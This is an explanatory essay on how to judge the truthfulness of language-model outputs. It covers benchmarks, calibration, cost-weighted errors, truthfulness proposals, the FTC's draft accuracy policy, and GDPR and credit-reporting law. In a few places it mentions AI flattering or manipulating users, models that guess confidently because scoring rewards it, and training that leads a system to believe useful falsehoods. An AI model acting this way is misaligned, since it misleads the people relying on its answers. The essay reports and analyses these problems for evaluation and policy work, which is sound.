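# Judging the truthfulness of AI outputs by the decisions they feed

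## Accuracy, calibration and the cost of an error

There are two broad ways to judge the truthfulness of AI outputs: counting how often statements are false, regardless of their use, and estimating how much harm a false statement would cause in the decision that relies on it. The choice matters a good deal for large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and compose text by predicting likely continuations of their input. People who grant credit, treat patients, decide benefit claims and judge cases now use facts, summaries and predictions from AI systems, and some of these are wrong. Researchers call a confident, plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination.

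A process is consequential when somebody acts on its output and a false output could seriously harm somebody's health or finances, or deprive them of liberty or an entitlement. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang et al., 2026) contrasts a mistake in a practice algebra problem, which a student can often correct with little harm, with a wrong medication dose, which may cause an overdose or delay urgent treatment. The same model could make both mistakes, but they differ in their stakes, meaning who loses what if a decision rests on the false output. The chance of undoing an error matters too. A wrong figure in a draft that two colleagues will check is less dangerous than the same figure in a letter that stops a payment.

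### How accuracy is usually scored

A developer who wants to know how factual a model is will normally run it on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers. SimpleQA, which Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced at OpenAI, is a typical one. It has 4,326 short questions, such as which American television station first showed a particular reality series. Each question has a single answer that should not change over time, and two people had to reach that answer independently before the question went in. A second language model compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. (The reference answers have faults of their own: Wei and colleagues put the benchmark's error rate at around 3%.)

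The accuracy score is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. Every error counts the same, and an "I don't know" counts the same as an error, because neither adds to the score.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that when only accuracy is scored, a model that always guesses will tend to outscore an otherwise identical model that leaves blanks, because a guess can gain a point but cannot lose one. They compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and left the rest blank. By accuracy o4-mini is the better model, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues also found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave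 essentially no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave a little.

Some newer tests penalize errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, reports accuracy, a hallucination rate and an index. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model failed to get right, which also include abstentions and partial answers. The index subtracts wrong answers from right ones and runs from −100 to 100. At launch the best index score was 4.8. On a later Artificial Analysis leaderboard, the top index score was 44 and the best accuracy was 67%. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy.

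All of this concerns short questions, which are the simple case. A summary of a benefit file may contain dozens of claims, and it can mislead by leaving something out. Wei and colleagues left open whether a model that does well on short questions also does well on long answers.

### Abstention and calibration

Abstention means declining to answer, or saying that the answer is not known. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention research, describes it as the ideal behaviour when a model faces uncertainty. But the user still needs the information and has to get it somewhere else.

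A system needs some usable signal of how likely its answer is to be right if it is to abstain at the right moments. That signal is trustworthy when it is calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. Kalai and colleagues borrow an example from the statistician A. P. Dawid, in which it rains on about 30% of the days for which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. Likewise, 80% of the answers that a calibrated model gives with 80% confidence are right.

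Researchers can measure calibration by asking a model to attach a percentage to each answer. Wei and colleagues did this, and also asked a model the same question 100 times and used the frequency of its most common answer as its confidence. Researchers often summarize the results with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. A wrong answer has a squared gap of 0.81 if given with 90% confidence, but only 0.09 if given with 30%. Someone who guesses blindly among four options and reports 25% confidence each time will average 0.1875.

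ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 15 models through 200 multiple-choice questions and found that five of them did worse than that blind guesser, several of these despite reasonable accuracy. They also stress that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. This second comparison seems weak, since the two models in question have the same Brier score to three decimal places. The Brier score is not a pure measure of calibration in any case, because it also improves as a model gets more answers right.

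*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that models were overconfident on average, most of all on difficult tests, but substantially underconfident on easy ones. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case of overconfidence in research mathematics. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked out 100 open conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. Its average stated chance of success was 62%, but it settled about 10%. Part of that gap may come from the selection, since the highest estimates also tend to be the most inflated.

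Good calibration does not make a system truthful. As Kalai and colleagues note, a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

### True, warranted, and safe to act on

The phrase "truthful enough" conflates three different things. Whether a statement that a claimant's savings are below the limit for a benefit is true depends on what is in the claimant's accounts, regardless of how the statement is used.

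The evidence someone needs before making a claim can depend on how the claim will be used. A caseworker might make a claim to a colleague after glancing at one bank statement, but want to see every account before putting the same claim in a decision letter.

Whether a statement is safe to act on depends on the action and on what happens if the statement is false. Good evidence for a statement is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for acting on it. Suppose the records make it 95% likely that a patient has no allergy to penicillin. A doctor can reasonably say that the patient probably has none, but may still be wrong to prescribe penicillin if another antibiotic would work nearly as well. Similarly, a 5% chance that a building is on fire is reason enough to walk outside, even though it doesn't justify announcing that the building is on fire.

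Only the standards for asserting a claim or acting on it can vary with the stakes, not its truth. A decision-relative standard of truthfulness sets its demands by the decision an output serves and how much harm an error would do there. It may excuse an error that does little harm, but it cannot make the error true. A uniform standard is the same however the output is used. It needs a defense other than the fact that truth does not depend on the stakes, because supporters of either standard can accept that fact.

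### Two models and a thousand benefit files

An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. A benefits agency tests two models by having each summarise the same 1,000 files. Model A makes errors in 40 summaries. Ten of those errors are serious, such as omitting a disability and causing a claimant to lose a payment, and the other 30 are minor, such as misspelling a street name. Model B makes errors in 60 summaries, of which 2 are serious and 58 minor. If a summary counts as accurate only when it has no errors, A scores 96% and B scores 94%.

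An error's cost is the loss it causes, measured in units that allow comparison with other errors. If a minor error costs 1 and a serious one costs 100, model A's 10 serious and 30 minor errors cost 10 × 100 + 30 = 1,030. Model B's 2 serious and 58 minor errors cost 2 × 100 + 58 = 258, about a quarter as much, even though model B is less accurate.

The figure of 100 is arbitrary, but the result does not depend much on it. Let *s* be the weight of a serious error, where a misspelt street name has a weight of 1. Model A's errors total 10*s* + 30 and model B's total 2*s* + 58, so the two are equal when *s* = 3.5. Anyone who thinks a lost payment is worse than three and a half misspelt street names should prefer B. The agency only has to agree on whether *s* is above or below 3.5.

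It does have to sort errors correctly into serious and minor, and it needs enough serious ones. Twelve is not many. If the two models were equally prone to serious errors, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would still occur by chance about 4% of the time.

Using the accuracy score amounts to setting *s* = 1. Other scores also have built-in weights. The AA-Omniscience index deducts one point for every wrong answer, and in the October 2026 version of its general ranking of models, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave factual accuracy a weight of 10% and the avoidance of hallucination 5%. Those weights may be reasonable for comparing models in general, but a benefits agency has no particular reason to use them.

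### When to answer and when to abstain

Error costs also settle when a system should answer at all. Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs *L*. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score from answering is

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *L* = *p*(1 + *L*) − *L*.

This is better than the 0 for abstaining only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). When errors carry no penalty, the threshold is 0 and the best policy is always to guess, as it is under the accuracy score. The threshold is 0.5 when *L* = 1, 0.75 when *L* = 3, and 0.9 when *L* = 9.

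The same reasoning gives a decision threshold, the probability above which acting on a claim is better than not acting. If acting on a true claim gains *G*, and acting on a false one loses *H*, the threshold is *H*/(*G* + *H*). Suppose penicillin is better than the alternative by 1 unit if the patient has no allergy, and worse by 200 if the patient has one. The doctor then needs to be more than 99.5% sure that there is no allergy, so 95% is far too low.

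In practice, abstaining usually has a drawback too. If a model declines to summarise a file, a caseworker has to read it. Lei and colleagues add a penalty *C* for refusing a question that has an answer, which lowers the threshold for answering to (*L* − *C*)/(1 + *L*). With *L* = 9 and *C* = 2, it drops from 0.9 to 0.7, and a high enough penalty brings it to zero.

The rule also depends on a reliable *p*. A model might assign 95% confidence to each answer in a batch of which only 60% are right. With *L* = 9, its confidence would exceed the threshold, so it would answer and lose an average of 3 points per question (0.6 − 0.4 × 9), whereas not answering would score 0. The higher the stakes, the more the rule depends on calibration, and Moore's results suggest that calibration is worst on hard questions.

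A test can also penalise errors without weighting them by their stakes. Setting *L* = 1 for every question discourages some guessing, but it treats a wrong acronym and a wrong load limit for a lift as equally bad. A decision-relative test needs to vary *L* with how the answer will be used.

### What divides the main positions

The main positions differ on who should set *L*, and whether anyone should. Some people want one standard for every use. In parts of law and regulation, the test is instead whether information or a product is fit for the purpose it serves. Decision theorists value an answer by how much it improves the choice that follows, a measure they call the value of information. Other people think the system should report calibrated probabilities and leave the threshold to the user. Still others would judge the whole process, including human review, by the errors that remain.

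Much of the disagreement depends on three questions that evidence can help answer. The first is whether weighting errors by their consequences changes which real models are judged better, as it did for A and B, or whether the most accurate models also tend to make the fewest serious errors. The second is whether anyone can know in advance how serious an error's consequences will be. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier version of their 2026 paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues called penalties that reflect real-world harm impractical because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. The third is whether human reviewers catch the serious errors. If the agency's staff caught all of them and no minor ones, model A would leave 30 errors and model B 58, and A would be the better choice after all.

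## The case for one standard whatever the use

Someone can accept that some errors do far more harm than others and still want a single standard of truthfulness for every use. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) take this position, or something close to it, in *Truthful AI*. They acknowledge that not all falsehoods are equally harmful, but they think a rule against harm would be hard to enforce and would miss a lot of the damage, so a rule against false statements would protect people better.

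### Negligent falsehoods

In *Truthful AI*, Evans and colleagues set a basic target they call narrow truthfulness, which means that an AI system should avoid stating falsehoods. This standard doesn't depend on why the system made a statement or how a listener reacted, and the system can almost always stay silent. Broad truthfulness would also require a system to be clear and well calibrated, and not to mislead people with true statements. Evans and colleagues want AI to have these qualities too, but consider them too vague to enforce.

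Even a ban on falsehoods needs adjusting before anyone can apply it. The people who check a statement often do not know whether it is true, so they can only object to statements that are "unacceptably likely to be false". The AI system may also have had no way of knowing. A negligent falsehood is therefore a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. If a bank statement in a benefit file shows savings below the limit and a model's summary puts them above it, the falsehood is negligent. If the bank made the mistake and the model repeated it, the summary is false but not negligent.

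What is feasible depends on the information the system had and on how well AI systems of the time can understand the subject. The standard therefore rises as the technology improves, so an error excusable in 2021 may be negligent now.

### Why judge the statement

A rule that targeted harm directly would require someone to trace what happened after each false statement, which is slow and expensive. Evans and colleagues add that such a rule would miss people who suffer only indirectly or who never find out that a system deceived them. A claimant who is wrongly told that she does not qualify for a benefit may not apply, and nobody will record the loss.

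A rule could also target intention, as the law on human lying often does. It is unclear what an intention to deceive would be in an AI system. The nearest workable idea is honesty, in the sense that a system asserts only what it believes. The two properties look similar when written out:

- Truthful: for every statement *S*, if the system states *S*, then *S* is true.
- Honest: for every statement *S*, if the system states *S*, then it believes *S*.

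An evaluator can check truthfulness by comparing a statement with the world, but checking honesty requires finding out what the system believes. To escape an honesty rule, a developer could build a system whose beliefs are hard to identify. Honesty is even harder to check in products that combine several systems. A network of AI systems could produce a falsehood without any part of it contradicting its own beliefs, just as a company spokesperson can sincerely repeat something that her colleagues know to be false. Honesty rules could also backfire. If training rewards a system both for being honest and for making a useful false claim, the system can satisfy both by coming to believe the claim.

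Both definitions have a loophole because a system that never says anything satisfies them perfectly. Evans and colleagues respond that developers must also aim for usefulness. A rule against falsehoods therefore can't settle how often a model should abstain, which the penalty for refusing in the formula above was meant to do.

They sketch two kinds of institution for enforcement. Adjudication bodies would rule on challenged statements, and certification bodies would assess whether a system as a whole is reliably truthful, before and after its release. An industry could set these up itself, or a government could legislate. The developer or whoever instructed the system would be responsible for a negligent falsehood, depending on which mainly caused it.

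### Where the stakes come back in

This leaves open how likely "unacceptably likely" is. Evans and colleagues say that the line should probably vary with the context. One of their examples concerns confidence, not stakes. A statement that is more likely true than false may still be unacceptable if the system made it sound far more certain than it was. But they also suggest that users may want different standards for an AI that gives legal information and one that recommends television programmes, and the obvious reason is that bad legal information can do more damage.

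They suggest that a minimum standard might apply to all commercial uses of such systems, but that particular fields could have stricter ones. In the notation used earlier, a rule that no system may assert anything less than 90% likely to be true would set *L* = 9 for everyone, and a field such as law could set it higher. A hospital or benefits agency that wanted to set *L* for each decision would still disagree, but mostly about who should set *L* and how finely it should vary.

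### Small errors that add up

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) make a different argument for a uniform standard in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* They worry less about blatant hallucinations than about subtle mistakes that only an expert would notice. They call the problem careless speech, which covers answers to factual prompts that an average user would reasonably take as authoritative, but that contain errors, leave out vital context, draw on a single school of thought, give no sign of uncertainty or cite sources badly.

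Some of their examples look trivial, such as ChatGPT giving the wrong birthplace for one of the three researchers in a short biography written in the style of a pirate. In a less trivial example, someone asked Microsoft's Bing why the former British prime minister Boris Johnson had been indicted. He never was, but Bing invented a scandal and linked to a real newspaper article that did not support it.

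Wachter and colleagues argue that the main harm is collective and builds up over time. Language models tend to repeat what appears most often in their training data, so majority accounts of history or science crowd out minority ones. People then publish the output, and developers train later models on it. Errors and omissions can spread this way even if the original answer harmed none of its readers.

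If this is right, any test that looks at decisions one at a time and excuses errors that do little harm to each one would miss the damage to shared knowledge.

The argument works better against some decision-relative standards than others. Suppose 100 million answers each contain a small error that costs the reader one cent in wasted time. A test that ignores errors costing less than a dollar would count no loss, while a test that adds up the costs would count $1 million. Now suppose each error also does two cents of damage to other people who later rely on the same faulty record. The true loss is $3 million, and a test confined to the reader's own decision counts only a third of it. Adding two cents to the cost of every error, whatever the answer was for, would correct this. That is a good reason for a minimum penalty that applies everywhere, but not for treating a wrong birthplace and a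 wrong drug dose alike.

The size of that minimum is unknown. Wachter and colleagues say these harms are hard to measure, and they offer a plausible mechanism and some examples rather than an estimate. Anyone who thinks the collective damage is large compared with the damage to individual users will want a nearly uniform standard. But if the collective damage is small, it matters little when the output feeds a serious decision, because an error there will do much more direct harm.

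"Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?" argues that existing law does little about careless speech. European rules on harmful speech cover injury, reputation, privacy, discrimination and public safety, and a subtly wrong answer about history does not fit neatly under any of these. The paper also finds few explicit duties to tell the truth in EU law. Those that exist tend to be vague or aspirational, and mostly bind particular professions, sectors or state institutions rather than private companies.

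They therefore propose a new legal duty to minimise careless speech, imposed on providers of general-purpose language models and of commercial applications built on them. Providers would have to align their models with reliable sources through open, democratic processes, and make it a design goal to draw on a representative range of sources. Like the negligence test in *Truthful AI*, this is a duty to take care, so a single false answer would not necessarily breach it. But it is much broader, because a response can be true in every sentence and still be careless. A drawback, which Wachter and colleagues accept, is that observers can justifiably disagree about whether a given output is careless. Evans and colleagues were trying to avoid this kind of vagueness.

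### Comparison, unknown uses and mislabelling

A single standard also has practical advantages. A common score lets a buyer compare many models cheaply and lets researchers follow progress from year to year. A score that reflects how much harm each kind of error does in one hospital is of little use to a bank.

This is a good argument for common measurements, but it does not require common weights. A testing company could publish how many errors of each type a model made and let buyers weight them. In the benefits agency example, the counts of serious and minor errors are enough to rank the two models for any value of *s*, but the accuracy scores alone are not. It would still be difficult to agree on the types, since an error that is minor for one buyer may be serious for another.

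Another practical argument is that a provider can meet a single standard without knowing what its model's answers are for. Providers of general-purpose models often don't know this, because the same model may help a student revise and a doctor prescribe, and a casual summary may later end up in an official file.

A lower bar for low-stakes uses would also give companies a reason to describe their products as low-stakes. Product notices collected by Wachter and colleagues suggest how they might do this. Google introduced its chatbot Bard as a "creative and helpful collaborator" that would make users more productive, while a disclaimer described it as an experiment that might give inaccurate responses. Microsoft told Bing's users that they could "get an actual answer", but also that they should double-check the facts before making decisions. If the declared use set the standard, disclaimers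 like these could lower it while the advertising still attracted people with serious questions. A regulator could weaken the incentive to mislabel by going by the foreseeable use instead, but someone would then have to establish what the foreseeable uses are.

### Inaccuracy as consumer deception

The US government has tried to bring the accuracy of AI outputs under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, an existing general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), from the law blog Inside Privacy, explains that the order directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, to say how Section 5 applies when developers alter outputs to comply with state laws. According to the FTC (2026), the order addressed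 state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models". The commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments on a draft policy, which they released on July 1, 2026.

The draft treats accuracy as something companies have promised. *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, quotes the draft's premise that companies have represented, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems are designed to serve users' objectives faithfully and accurately. Customers rely on this. Spencer Fane, another law firm, notes in *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* that the draft cites data showing that people accept AI answers without checking them more than 90% of the time. A company that secretly steers its system towards another goal therefore probably deceives them.

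The draft's test, quoted in ZwillGen's critique *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), is whether the developer built a model "to intentionally produce a worse output in service of another objective". The draft excludes hallucinations, which it regards as technological limitations, and a company can protect itself by clearly disclosing the other objective. The main example of a suspect law is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act. The FTC says this law appears to coerce companies into altering outputs for ideological ends, and that federal law overrides it where the two conflict.

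The FTC's test, as quoted, is uniform in one sense, since it does not mention what the user stands to lose. But unlike the standard in *Truthful AI*, it depends on why the system made a statement. An invented drug dose would pass the FTC's test because it is a hallucination, even if the developer could easily have prevented the error, while a secretly slanted list of film recommendations might fail. The test therefore seems to leave out most of the problem of making AI outputs truthful.

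Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, to count as deceptive a misleading claim must be "material", meaning that it is likely to affect the consumer's conduct or decision about a product. This legal test concerns the decision to buy or use a chatbot, and has little to do with the decisions that the chatbot's answers feed, such as whether to grant a benefit claim.

Critics object that many tasks have no single best answer, so nobody can say which output is "worse". When ZwillGen asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century, all three chose Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but ChatGPT added Albert Einstein while Claude and Gemini added Henry Ford. Summaries and advice involve similar choices about what to include and emphasise. The advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) argue in a joint comment that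 there is also no "unaltered" model to use as a baseline of truth. ZwillGen makes the same point about abstention. Developers have to choose when a model should guess and when it should admit uncertainty, and reducing errors often means giving up some answers. In the earlier formula, every model behaves as if *L* had some value, but no value is the natural one.

The draft partly anticipates this. According to Spencer Fane, it accepts that systems legitimately balance accuracy against brevity, clarity and relevance, and that users may ask for inaccurate output, for instance in fiction. One can also reply that a question with several good answers may still have bad ones. A list of influential Americans that included Napoleon would be wrong on any view. This reply supports a ban on false statements, which is all that narrow truthfulness requires, but it is much less help in testing whether one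 summary is worse than another.

Others object to the legal theory or to the politics. In a comment to the FTC, Sayyed (2026) shares the agency's concern for people who rely on AI in consequential decisions, but argues that its theory of an implied promise departs from established doctrine on deception. ZwillGen would rather hold companies to the claims they actually make and ask for the evidence behind them. The advocacy group Free Press (2026) objects to the government deciding what is true. Evans and colleagues had warned in 2021 that political interests could capture a body that judges truth and use it for censorship or propaganda. To guard against this, they suggested acting only against egregious untruths and leaving systems free to propose unconventional views, but the FTC's test is not limited in that way.

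The draft has not become final policy, as far as the public record shows. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register on July 7 as a proposal with no effective date. The comment period closed on July 31, and the agency is processing the responses, according to the latest entry in Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026). Even a final version would have limited force because, as the law firm BCLP points out in *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), a policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance.

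### True statements that mislead

The most serious problem for narrow truthfulness is that people can be harmred by statements that are all true. One of model A's serious errors was leaving a disability out of a summary. Every sentence in such a summary may be true, so it could pass. A misspelt street name would fail, because the correct spelling was in the file and the model could easily have copied it. For the benefits agency, a strict rule against negligent falsehoods might catch errors that hardly matter and miss some that cost claimants money.

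Evans and colleagues answer this with what they call truthfulness amplification, in which the user asks a truthful system follow-up questions about its earlier statement, such as whether a trusted third party would judge it misleading. A caseworker could ask whether the summary omits any health condition in the file, and a false "no" would break the rule. The agency could even automate that question for every file. But someone first has to work out that the question should be about health conditions, and that depends on what the summary is for.

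The broader definition from Wachter and colleagues has the same problem. They count a response as careless if it lacks vital context, but what is vital depends on the reader's purpose. A claimant's disability is vital in a summary for a benefit decision but may be irrelevant in one for updating an address. Although an evaluator can identify a false statement without knowing how it will be used, it is much harder to see how they could identify a harmful omission that way.

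Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *The Accuracy Paradox in Large Language Models*, argue that regulators who rely heavily on accuracy misdiagnose the harm. An accuracy measure does not detect flattery, subtle manipulation or a false impression of consensus, since none of these requires a false statement. They also argue that pursuing accuracy can be counterproductive, because output that looks accurate encourages people to trust it passively.

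Much of this is an objection to using accuracy as the only measure, and supporters of a uniform standard can accept it. Wachter and colleagues' definition already covers one-sided sources and missing signs of uncertainty, and they would apply it to factual answers on any subject.

Trust is a harder problem, because a more accurate model can leave people worse off if they check it less. Suppose a model gets 10% of its answers wrong, and users check 80% of all answers and catch every error in those. Errors then survive in 2% of answers. If a better model gets only 4% wrong but users check just 30%, errors survive in 2.8%. These numbers are invented, and users may not relax nearly that much. If they do, weighting errors by their stakes would not solve the problem either, because the extra harm comes from how people respond to the output. An evaluator would have to test the model together with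 the people who use it.

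## How data protection and credit reporting law judge accuracy by purpose

Courts were judging the accuracy of records about people long before chatbots wrote them. In both the European Union and the United States, accuracy depends partly on what the record is for. Judges applying EU data protection law start from the organisation's reason for holding the data, while those applying American credit reporting law start from the person who reads a report and what that person is likely to decide.

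### What a record is a record of

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since May 2018. It covers personal data, any information relating to an identifiable person, and places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Controllers must take every reasonable step to erase or correct data that are "inaccurate, having regard to the purposes for which they are processed". The UK kept this wording in its own GDPR after leaving the EU.

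The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, has mainly used the phrase about purposes to work out which fact a record has to match, though one could read it as permission to tolerate harmless errors.

Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed the same open-book exam four times and then asked the accountants' institute for all the personal data it held about him. The institute sent 17 documents but withheld his exam script. The Irish data protection regulator agreed that the script was not personal data. One problem with calling it personal data was that candidates might try to use their right to correct inaccurate personal data to correct their wrong answers.

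In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), decided under the directive that preceded the GDPR, the CJEU held that Nowak's exam script was personal data and judged its accuracy by the purpose for which the answers were collected. The institute wanted to find out what he knew at the time of the exam, and his mistakes help show that. Suppose he wrote that a company's cost of capital was 8% when it was 11%. The script would still be an accurate record of his answer, and changing it to 11% would make the record false. The script would be inaccurate if the institute had mixed up two candidates' papers or lost some of his pages, or if a comment misreported the examiner's assessment.

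The CJEU applied the same principle in its March 2025 Deldits judgment. VP, an Iranian national, had obtained refugee status in Hungary in 2014 on the basis of their transgender identity. Medical certificates stated that VP was born female and had a male gender identity, but the asylum authority registered VP as female. VP asked for a correction in 2022, and the authority refused because VP had not provided proof of gender reassignment surgery.

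According to the Court of Justice's press release, *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025), the Hungarian court had to check the entry against the purpose for which the authority collected it. If the purpose was to identify VP, the entry would appear to refer to VP's lived gender identity rather than the one assigned at birth, so "female" would be wrong. The ruling, *Case C-247/23, Deldits* (2025), allows an authority to ask for relevant and sufficient evidence of an error, but not for evidence of surgery.

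In both cases the purpose determines what the entry is about. Whether the entry is right then depends on the facts, however much harm an error would do. If the stakes matter under the GDPR's accuracy rule, they probably affect the duty to take "every reasonable step", since a step that is excessive for a mailing list may be reasonable for a benefit file.

Judging accuracy by purpose also helps with omissions, which a ban on false statements covers poorly. People can have incomplete data about them completed, "taking into account the purposes of the processing", according to the judgment extracts in *CJEU Case C-247/23 / Judgment* (2025), published by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA). A claimant could rely on this if a summary written for a benefit decision left out their disability.

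### An accurate record and an accurate model

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, distinguishes two meanings of accuracy in *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023). In data protection law, accuracy applies to information about a person, which must not be incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact. Statistical accuracy is essentially a model's accuracy score.

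A model's statistical accuracy can differ from the accuracy of what it records about a particular person. A summary that faithfully repeats a bank's mistake would pass a test of summarising, but the benefits agency would still hold a wrong figure about the claimant. A model with poor statistical accuracy may also get a particular claimant's balance right.

The ICO wants organisations to label many model outputs in their records as guesses about what someone is like or will do, and it does not require a model to be right every time. A record that a model estimated a 30% chance of default can be accurate even if the borrower repays in full, although the estimate may be poor, whereas a record that the borrower "will default" may turn out to be false. This resembles the reasoning in Nowak. The label only helps if the person deciding on the loan takes it into account.

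The ICO also regards overall statistical accuracy as "not a particularly useful measure". If 90% of the emails reaching an inbox are spam, a filter that marks every email as spam is 90% accurate but useless. The ICO tells organisations to consider each kind of error separately and to prioritise avoiding some, depending on how severe the risks are. For example, wrongly rejecting a qualified job applicant denies that person an opportunity, while wrongly selecting an unqualified one for interview wastes some time. The ICO also wants organisations to monitor a system more often when its errors could affect people more.

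The ICO's guidance is much closer to a decision-relative standard than anything in the CJEU's two judgments. In Nowak, the purpose determined what the exam script had to record, but under the guidance it also affects how many errors a model may make and which kinds matter most.

In 2024 the regulator applied this approach to generative AI in a consultation paper, *Generative AI third call for evidence*, which ties the accuracy required to how a specific application is used. A model that helps game designers with storylines may attach invented facts to real people, because nobody is meant to believe them. If a model summarises customer complaints, its summaries must reflect the documents and contain correct information about the customer. The more people use a model to make decisions about others, or rely on it for information rather than inspiration, the more accuracy should guide its design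 and testing.

The ICO says that a developer whose model is not accurate enough for serious uses should do more than call the product creative. The developer should stop people from putting the model to those uses, for example through contract terms or by analysing how customers use it. The ICO also expects developers to give clear information about reliability and to research whether users understand it.

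The ICO's summary of the responses, *Accuracy of training data and model outputs*, reports general agreement that the degree of accuracy should depend on purpose, but disagreement about who is responsible for it. AI developers pointed to deployers and users, since they choose the purpose. A respondent from the financial sector said developers remain primarily accountable for output quality even if they cannot foresee every use. One law firm worried that developers would put less effort into making models accurate if disclaimers were enough to comply. Evidence of support is limited, since the ICO received only about 25 responses, and of those who answered its survey, four agreed with its analysis and four were unsure. The ICO largely kept its position.

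The guidance gives no figures. A benefits agency choosing between models A and B would learn from it to look at the kinds of error each model makes, but not how many lost payments are too many.

### Complaints about ChatGPT

The European privacy group noyb has tried to use the accuracy principle against false statements by ChatGPT. Its first complaint, filed in Austria in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. Its second, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who had asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT generated a false account in which he had been convicted of murdering two of his sons and sentenced to 21 years in prison, and had tried to kill a third (Fortune, 2025).

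A wrong birthday does far less harm than an invented murder conviction, but noyb bases both complaints on the same principle. According to its page on the Norwegian case, noyb asks the regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the model (train it further) so that it stops producing inaccurate results. This is harder than correcting a register, because a language model has no entry for Holmen that someone can find and overwrite, and it may give a different answer the next time.

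Neither complaint appears to have produced a ruling. The Austrian regulator concluded that it did not have sole jurisdiction over one of them, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission passed that complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. noyb's case record, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed it as pending in December 2025. The commission had also taken over the Holmen complaint and was still handling it in October 2026, according to Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*. The commission's report on five years of supervising AI, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), has chapters on transparency, legal basis and data minimisation, but none on accuracy.

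The Irish regulator may have to decide whether an invented statement about a real person is personal data. Jansen argues that this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. If Jansen is right, the answer about Holmen seems an easy case, because he asked a factual question and the reply read like a fact. Knowing ChatGPT's purpose would also help, but it writes fiction and answers questions about real people in the same window, so a single purpose for the whole product would fit one of these uses badly. This makes the ICO's approach of looking at a specific application harder to apply to ChatGPT.

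Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* reports that on March 18, 2026, the Court of Rome annulled the Italian regulator's decision to fine OpenAI €15 million for several breaches of the GDPR. Anyone asking how the accuracy principle applies to a chatbot therefore still has to reason from cases about exam scripts and registers.

Recent reforms have not changed the wording of the accuracy principle but could affect its reach. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, would change the neighbouring Article 5(1)(b), on using data for new purposes, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. This change matters indirectly, because a record that is accurate enough for its original purpose may not be accurate enough for a new one. The Commission also proposed changing the definition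 of personal data, and a narrower definition would leave less information subject to the accuracy duty. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, opposed reopening the definition.

The Council of the EU announced on October 21 that the member states had agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they want to keep the existing definition. They must now negotiate with the European Parliament. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 likewise revised the rule on new purposes without rewriting the accuracy principle. The ICO is reviewing its guidance on statistical accuracy because of that act.

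### Maximum possible accuracy

American law on credit reports is older and has produced many more decisions about accuracy. Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) in 1970. It covers consumer reporting agencies, which collect or evaluate information about people and supply it to others who decide on credit, insurance, employment and similar matters. When an agency prepares a report, it must "follow reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" of the information about the person the report describes.

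The words "reasonable procedures" make the rule much less strict, and less uniform, than "maximum possible" suggests. A company can issue a false report without breaking the rule if it took reasonable care. In *Philbin v. Trans Union* (1996), a federal appeals court explained that judging reasonableness involves weighing the potential harm from an inaccuracy against the burden of preventing it. Suppose a company could compare dates of birth as well as names for 5 cents a report, and that this would prevent one wrongly attributed criminal record in every 10,000 reports. Preventing each error would cost $500, which would be cheap if people typically lost a job because of such an error.

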